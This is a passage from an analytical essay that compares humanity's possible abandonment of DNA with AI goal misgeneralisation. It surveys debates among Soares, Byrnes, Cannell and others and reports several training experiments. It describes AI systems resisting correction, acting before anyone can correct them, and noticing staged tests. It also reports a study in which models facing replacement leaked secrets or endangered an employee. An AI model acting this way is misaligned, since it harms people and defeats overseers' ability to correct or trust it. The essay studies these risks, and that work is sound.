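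Hanson made a similar forecast in *If Uploads Come First* (2001), an essay dating from 1994. He argues that cheap, fast copying could make Darwinian selection a powerful influence on human values again. Most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short, and wages would fall as their numbers grew. In *ems evolve* (2017), Bayesian Investor reports that Hanson's later book about a society of emulations, *The Age of Em*, prompted a number of worries about where such evolution might lead, but doesn't share them.

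Bostrom notes that average income has risen for the last two centuries because the economy grew faster than the population. He argues that no economy could grow as fast as a population of uploads who copied themselves freely, so unless society limited copying, average income would fall until uploads could not afford more copies. A welfare system that guaranteed every upload a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt.

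He describes two ways in which competition could then go wrong. In one, uploads save money by hiring specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, then their decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals outcompete those who insist on doing their own thinking. Eventually the economy might consist of complex systems in which nobody is conscious. In the other, workers remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive work, because time spent on jokes, friendship or music no longer helps anyone to multiply.

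Bostrom warns that these outcomes could happen but doesn't claim that they will. He doesn't mind the loss of DNA, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. He worries about the loss of consciousness and enjoyment. An upload who loved dancing could lose out to its rivals in the same way as a holdout.

### Surviving as a small minority

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one kind of being can outcompete another. The first may take the second's resources until the second dies out, or the second may survive, perhaps without shrinking in number, while its share of the population and wealth keeps falling. The table above shows only the latter sense, because nothing in it harms the holdouts.

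Their survival would depend largely on whether they kept their property. People who lost their jobs to cheap uploads could still live on rent and investments, and *If Uploads Come First* predicts that total wealth would rise so much that everyone could gain, if necessary by taxing uploads rather than trying to segregate them. But large families would divide an inheritance quickly. If a family grew as fast as the Amish population, its wealth would have to grow by about 3% a year, after living expenses, for each descendant to be as rich as the ancestors.

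Bostrom gives several reasons why property rights might not be enough. Powerful newcomers could steal from slower rivals, or get governments to pass laws in their favour. If every copy had a vote, an upload could create its own majority by copying itself. Even perfect enforcement would protect only what people already owned, so unclaimed resources in space would go mostly to whoever could expand fastest.

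Reserved land would give holdouts a place to live, but it would also limit their numbers. Amish families founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, partly because they needed affordable farmland. Holdouts on a reserve that couldn't expand would eventually have to have smaller families or send some children away, and either would end their growth. They could continue indefinitely at a steady size, as long as their neighbours respected the boundary.

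A single country might not be able to preserve less productive ways of life. Bostrom argues that a government that protected them would fall behind rivals that didn't, and might abandon the policy even before those rivals overran it. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution for long. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. With no outside competitors, it could tax or restrict copying and subsidise whatever it chose to preserve.

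He allows for another route if advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance. Some weaker groups might then join the winning side early in a conflict in return for a lasting guarantee. But he thinks this has serious drawbacks and risks, and the victorious alliance would be a kind of singleton anyway.

Bostrom wanted a singleton, or single world authority, to protect conscious, enjoyable lives, which wouldn't necessarily include lives that begin with DNA. An authority that valued genetic reproduction could preserve it on a modest amount of land, however many digital minds existed elsewhere. One that considered it cruel to have children without the best available technology could forbid genetic reproduction everywhere. Rival states would be more likely to leave it legal somewhere.

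## What the case implies for AI

Suppose that most people would give up genetic reproduction once they had good alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares would see this as a warning about AI. Five steps lead from the human case to a powerful AI that abandons what its developers trained it to pursue:

1. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, yet people came to want other things that used to go along with it.
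2. Once technology separates those things from fitness, most people choose the things they want.
3. Training resembles natural selection closely enough that an AI will also come to want things that merely went along with a high score.
4. A powerful AI will find options that separate those things from what its developers intended.
5. It will take those options before anybody can correct it.

The assumption that people would give up DNA is only the second step of the argument, and Sotala would dispute the first. In his view, selection favoured particular traits, such as caring about one's children, and people still have them. By this reasoning, a couple who accepted the DNA-replacement offer would be acting on a motive that selection gave them. Sotala thinks the human case may even be weak evidence that an AI would keep caring about human values as it became more capable.

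That is encouraging only if developers reward the thing they want. Selection favoured parental care, and people who accepted the offer would still care for their children but would not pass on their genes. If a company wants healthy patients but rewards a medical AI whenever doctors approve of its advice, it may get an AI that permanently cares about approval.

The human case makes it easier to accept that a powerful AI would find new options, since people with far less power have already found contraception. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the general problem that two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards. Training in an environment that doesn't distinguish them may therefore lead to "goal misgeneralisation", in which an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The result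 doesn't establish how often this happens. Most of the disagreement is about how closely AI training resembles natural selection and whether developers could correct an AI in time.

### Byrnes's four claims

In his 2023 exchange with Cannell, Byrnes separated four claims that people tend to confuse when they cite evolution. He stated them in terms of reward, the score that a learning algorithm adjusts a system to increase.

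The weakest claim is that a trained mind doesn't necessarily want its reward. Byrnes thought everyone agreed with this, and he offered humans as an example, since most people have never heard of inclusive genetic fitness and most who have still don't donate eggs or sperm. Cannell disagreed about the example because he thinks people have always wanted descendants. But one mind that wants something else is enough to support the claim, and a contented childless person is an example, so uploading adds no further support.

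Byrnes rejects the claim that a trained mind can't want its reward. Among eight billion people, there is almost certainly someone who understands genetic fitness and wants to maximise their own. So even if nearly everyone uploaded their minds, developers might still be able to train an AI to want the right thing.

His third claim leaves open the probability that the trained mind will fail catastrophically at what the reward measures if developers take no special precautions. Byrnes understood Soares to put it at perhaps 90% for advanced AI, but refused to give his own number without knowing more about the learning algorithm.

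One case is weak evidence of how often trained minds fail. Suppose someone starts out treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After seeing one failure, their average estimate rises from a half to two thirds, but they should still give a 25% chance that the true rate is below a half, and only a 19% chance that it is above 90%. The billions of people who uploaded wouldn't count as separate failures, because they all got their motives from the same evolutionary history. Even this calculation gives the human case generous weight, because it treats AI training as the same kind of process as evolution. Byrnes doubts that it is, and thinks AI training will look much more like the learning a person does within a lifetime.

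Mass uploading would matter most to the fourth claim, that a mind wanting something close to the target will end up achieving a lot of the target. Byrnes thinks this might be true in some cases but fails spectacularly in many others because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes hard for it. The more an AI can invent technology or reshape itself, the more ways it has to get what it wants without achieving the target. Byrnes says that if people uploaded and stopped using DNA, that would be an example of the claim failing. Wanting children is about as close to wanting genetic fitness as anyone could have hoped for in a Stone Age mind, yet it would not have kept people reproducing genetically.

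Cannell answered, correctly, that this hasn't happened yet. But he also said he hopes that what people want will eventually diverge from what spreads their genes, because otherwise life would be about reproducing forever. That hope is hard to reconcile with his optimism about AI, since a developer whose AI expressed the same hope about its own training would not be reassured by its good performance so far.

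In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell suggests measuring alignment as the dot product of two optimisers' aims. In the simplest version, an AI moves the world a distance *d* at an angle *θ* to the direction people want, and people gain *d* cos *θ*. At 60 degrees, an AI that moves the world 100 units gives people 50, and a stronger AI at the same angle gives them more. Cannell is right in this model that perfect alignment is a myth and unnecessary for success.

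But the picture assumes that the angle stays the same however far the AI goes. One of Cannell's critics objected that a powerful mind with slightly wrong aims reaches an entirely different range of options, where its aims may be no better aligned with the target than a random direction. In a space of *n* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√*n* in size, and as likely to be negative as positive. With 10,000 dimensions, moving the world 100 units would then typically bring people a gain or loss of about one unit. If most people gave up DNA, human history would be an example. For thousands of years, what people wanted led to more human DNA, but it would have stopped doing so once technology reached a certain level.

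### An AI that valued goodness as people value fitness

Soares goes further than Byrnes, claiming that if an AI's objectives included goodness the way human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The AI might care about friendship, art and fun, as people care about children, but also have other, stranger goals. The best outcome by any one standard is often extreme, and standards that agree about ordinary cases can differ widely about extreme ones. People invented condoms to have sex without pregnancy, and Soares imagines an AI inventing an equivalent that gives it everything it values but produces no real fun for anyone.

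For example, suppose a company trains an AI to run care homes and rewards it when the residents are cheerful. The AI comes to value cheerful conversation with old people. At first it can get this only by keeping the residents well fed, free of pain and in touch with their families. Later it becomes able to simulate residents who are cheerful all day and never fall ill, and it loses interest in the real ones. A couple who accepted the DNA-replacement offer would be abandoning their genes in a similar way.

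The implications for AI depend largely on whether people value their DNA at least mildly for its own sake or only because it comes with other things they want. Most couples might take the offer in either case, because even parents who were mildly fond of their genes might give them up for a much healthier child. If people are mildly attached to DNA itself, they would probably preserve some of it when doing so required little sacrifice, and an AI with a mild but real concern for people might do the same for us. If they value DNA only for what comes with it, they would have no motive to preserve it once they could get those things without it.

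A common rejoinder, which Soares discusses, is that an AI has to pursue its goals with a finite mind, among other intelligent beings who will treat it better if they can understand and trust it. Similar pressures made people fair, honest and kind, so they might make an AI that way too. On this view, an AI with those traits could have odd interests and still be good company. Soares calls this wishful thinking but leaves the argument for another occasion. A future of uploads would partly support each side. Uploaded people might be as kind as ever, so some traits would have survived a complete change of circumstances. But they would be kind to one another, which would not help their genes.

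### Two bars for success

Soares and Cannell also use different standards. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell's standard is survival, or a future whose value is well above zero. Soares's use of the word "particularly" suggests a higher standard, a future whose value is close to the most it could have been.

A future can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose most people upload, and the holdouts' population on Earth grows back to eight billion and stays there. The uploads settle a million other planetary systems, each of which could have supported eight billion people with DNA. The middle column gives the result for this future, judged by human DNA. The last column gives the result for a parallel future in which an AI leaves people the Earth and takes everything else for its own purposes.

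| | People with DNA, after most others upload | People with good lives, after an AI takes the rest |
|---|---|---|
| How many there are | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| How many there could have been | About 8,000 trillion | About 8,000 trillion |
| Does something valued survive? | Yes | Yes |
| Share of the attainable total | About one millionth | About one millionth |
| Is that most of what was attainable? | No | No |

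Two people could agree on every fact about the human case and still disagree about whether it is a warning. The last column would greatly relieve someone who mainly fears that AI will kill their family, but someone who hopes for a galaxy full of happy people would say that humanity had lost nearly everything.

An AI might also find the lower bar harder to pass than people would. People pass it because of the holdouts, who carry human DNA in their own bodies and only have to go on living and having children. AIs that stayed faithful to their training would instead have to protect us from the AIs that didn't. There might also be no faithful minority. Holdouts exist because people differ, but a million copies of one AI model are nearly identical, so if one would abandon its training in some situation, the others probably would too. Cannell's argument from large and varied populations would then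 offer little reassurance.

### What developers can do that natural selection could not

Natural selection couldn't prepare people for uploading, because it works only on differences in how organisms have already fared. But AI developers can think ahead. If they worry that an AI might copy itself to another computer, they can invent situations where it has the chance and reward it for not doing so.

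AI developers also have much finer control than evolution does. Pope points out that evolution adjusts only the simple circuitry that makes some experiences rewarding, and each person then learns from their own experiences. If someone learns the wrong lesson, evolution doesn't correct it. Developers choose an AI's training data and decide how much to reward each action. Byrnes adds that they typically update a model every second or faster, while evolution takes one small step every twenty years or so.

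However, foresight helps only with the options that developers foresee. When legislators close one tax loophole, accountants look for others, and an AI more capable than its developers would be in the accountants' position. Developers also can't safely offer an AI a real chance to seize power to see what it does, so they have to stage one, and a capable AI may notice that it is staged.

Cannell thinks natural selection made up for its lack of foresight by giving people several overlapping motives, so that if one failed, another would still lead to children. AI developers could copy this approach, which he calls defence in depth. But overlapping protections work only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A couple who accepted the DNA-replacement offer would still feel lust, love of babies and pride in their family. None of these motives would stop them from accepting, because none is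 tied to DNA itself.

A more important advantage is that developers can retrain an AI that behaves badly. TekhneMakre grants that if people could keep patching bad results indefinitely, the AI would eventually do what they really wanted. The worry is that the same process could produce a very powerful AI long before then. TekhneMakre adds that natural selection, given enough time, would also make people pursue genetic fitness more deliberately. In both cases, new powers may arrive before correction is complete. Developers can correct an AI thousands of times faster than natural selection can correct humans, but the AI's powers also grow thousands of times faster.

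A second difference follows from Pope's point that people had their motives long before biologists formulated the concept of genetic fitness in 1964. A language model learns what people mean by honesty, cruelty or consent from an enormous amount of human writing, before its developers train it to behave in any particular way. The developers might then be able to attach its motives directly to those concepts.

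Understanding a goal doesn't make anyone adopt it. Biologists have understood genetic fitness for sixty years, and they don't seem to donate sperm in large numbers. But they learned the concept as adults, when they already had other desires, so we can't tell from the human case what would have happened if they had learned it first.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, questions whether people's indifference to their genes is bad news. If selection had produced people who cared only about preserving their genes, he argues, the natural parallel would be an AI that cared only about preserving its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such an AI would have a strong reason to resist correction. By this parallel, parents who would let a doctor rewrite their child's DNA are a hopeful sign. Garfinkel admits that the argument feels a little sophistic. It also overlooks that an AI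 that didn't care about its parameters for their own sake could still protect them to keep pursuing another goal.

Garfinkel has a better example in people's reluctance to kill. Our ancestors who killed at random often died for it or became outcasts, and most people today find it very hard to kill anyone. This reluctance has carried over, imperfectly, into a very different world. It seems to weaken as the method becomes less like anything our ancestors used, so that killing with a drone is easier than killing with a rock. Garfinkel gives the human record on killing about a B-minus as reassurance for people who want to train AIs not to kill.

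A world that gave up DNA would deserve a much lower mark, perhaps because our ancestors never had to choose between a child and its DNA. By contrast, they met many situations in which killing and not killing had different consequences, so selection could act on the difference. If this explains the two results, an AI's motives should hold up best where its training separated the intended goal from the things that usually accompany it, and worst where it never did.

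### Selection without anyone to betray

People who gave up DNA would be what TekhneMakre calls selection-misaligned, because they would be pursuing something other than what selection favoured. TekhneMakre distinguishes this from being values-misaligned, which happens when one agent makes another that pursues a goal at the expense of its maker's goals. Evolution isn't an agent, so people can't be values-misaligned with it, and those who gave up DNA wouldn't be betraying anyone.

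TekhneMakre compares evolution to a program that searches for faster computer chips. The program narrows a vast number of designs to a few excellent ones, but it has no preference about what happens to the world once somebody builds them, whereas the engineers who run it do. AI developers are in the engineers' position, and they hope for things like a flourishing civilisation that the training process doesn't represent at all.

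The AI case involves three things: what the developers want, what training rewards, and what the AI ends up wanting. The human case has no counterpart to the first. The extra gap, between what developers want and what training rewards, can make matters worse, since the AI may end up wanting something different from both. But the two gaps can also cancel out. Suppose the people who rate a chatbot's answers tend to reward flattery, but the chatbot ends up caring about honesty, which is what its developers wanted. It would be selection-misaligned and still serve its developers very well. Proof that AIs end up wanting something other than what training rewards therefore wouldn't by itself show that they want something other than what their developers want.

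Soares accepts that evolution has no wishes, but this doesn't reassure him about AI. He says that even if evolution could tell us it had wanted us to stick to the genes, we wouldn't particularly care. He expects an AI to take the same attitude to us, and perhaps to decide that human wishes are too incoherent to count as clear goals. Unlike evolution, though, developers can tell an AI what they want early, while they still control its training.

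### Experiments on AI systems

Researchers can test how a different training history changes the goals of small AI systems, though nobody can rerun human evolution to see whether a different history would make people more attached to their DNA. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 simple agents to navigate mazes to an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained one point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for each move that didn't reach it. Twelve of the agents trained on one object each. The other 96 were copies of those twelve that went on to train on a second object. If an agent had trained only on red crosses, nothing in its training distinguished a goal of finding red things from a goal of finding crosses, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives distinguished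 a child from its DNA.

Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes that contained two objects. They ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had encountered in training. The agents had fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to calculate a score for each object, and the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Guessing would be right about half the time.

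Shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even when the second object lacked the preferred features. If the two objects did share a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned to value the second object's other feature much less, so reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences a good deal. Brown and Young also predicted these preferences quite accurately from the training history alone, using a model with only a few parameters. If developers could do this for advanced AI, they would know in advance which tempting offers a system was likely to accept. But these agents only chose between two objects put in front of them, whereas people invented contraception for themselves.

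A second experiment tests what happens when the concept comes before the motive. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) trained two copies of a language model on documents about the values it was supposed to have. The first copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the second copy's explained the same preferences by a fondness for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations that expressed those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since the conversations were identical, the difference came from the documents.

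Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. They placed a model in a company as an email agent and let it discover that it might be replaced, which it could prevent by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. Its training in good behaviour had consisted only of short conversations. One model acted harmfully in 68% of cases without the method and 5% with it, and another went from 54% to 7%. Training on examples that included written-out reasoning, without the explanatory documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. These results give some support to the view that an AI's grasp of human concepts gives developers an advantage that natural selection lacked. But the documents had discussed the fear of being shut down, so Li and colleagues had anticipated the kind of situation they later tested. Even at the 5% rate, an agent would still act harmfully about fifty times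 in a thousand such situations.

Early teaching doesn't always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports an experiment on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI system. The first was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, the second on as many documents about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three were then trained further in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies differed as expected. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the first two scored about the same. When the models carried out tasks as agents, all three behaved about equally well on average.

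The two results are compatible, because OpenAI used stories about AIs in general, without explaining a particular set of values, and left out the later training in good behaviour that Li and colleagues found necessary. OpenAI's models also went through a great deal of training for ability after the stories, and this affected their behaviour more than the stories did. A developer who taught an AI the right concepts first would still have to check whether it kept them through the training that made it powerful.
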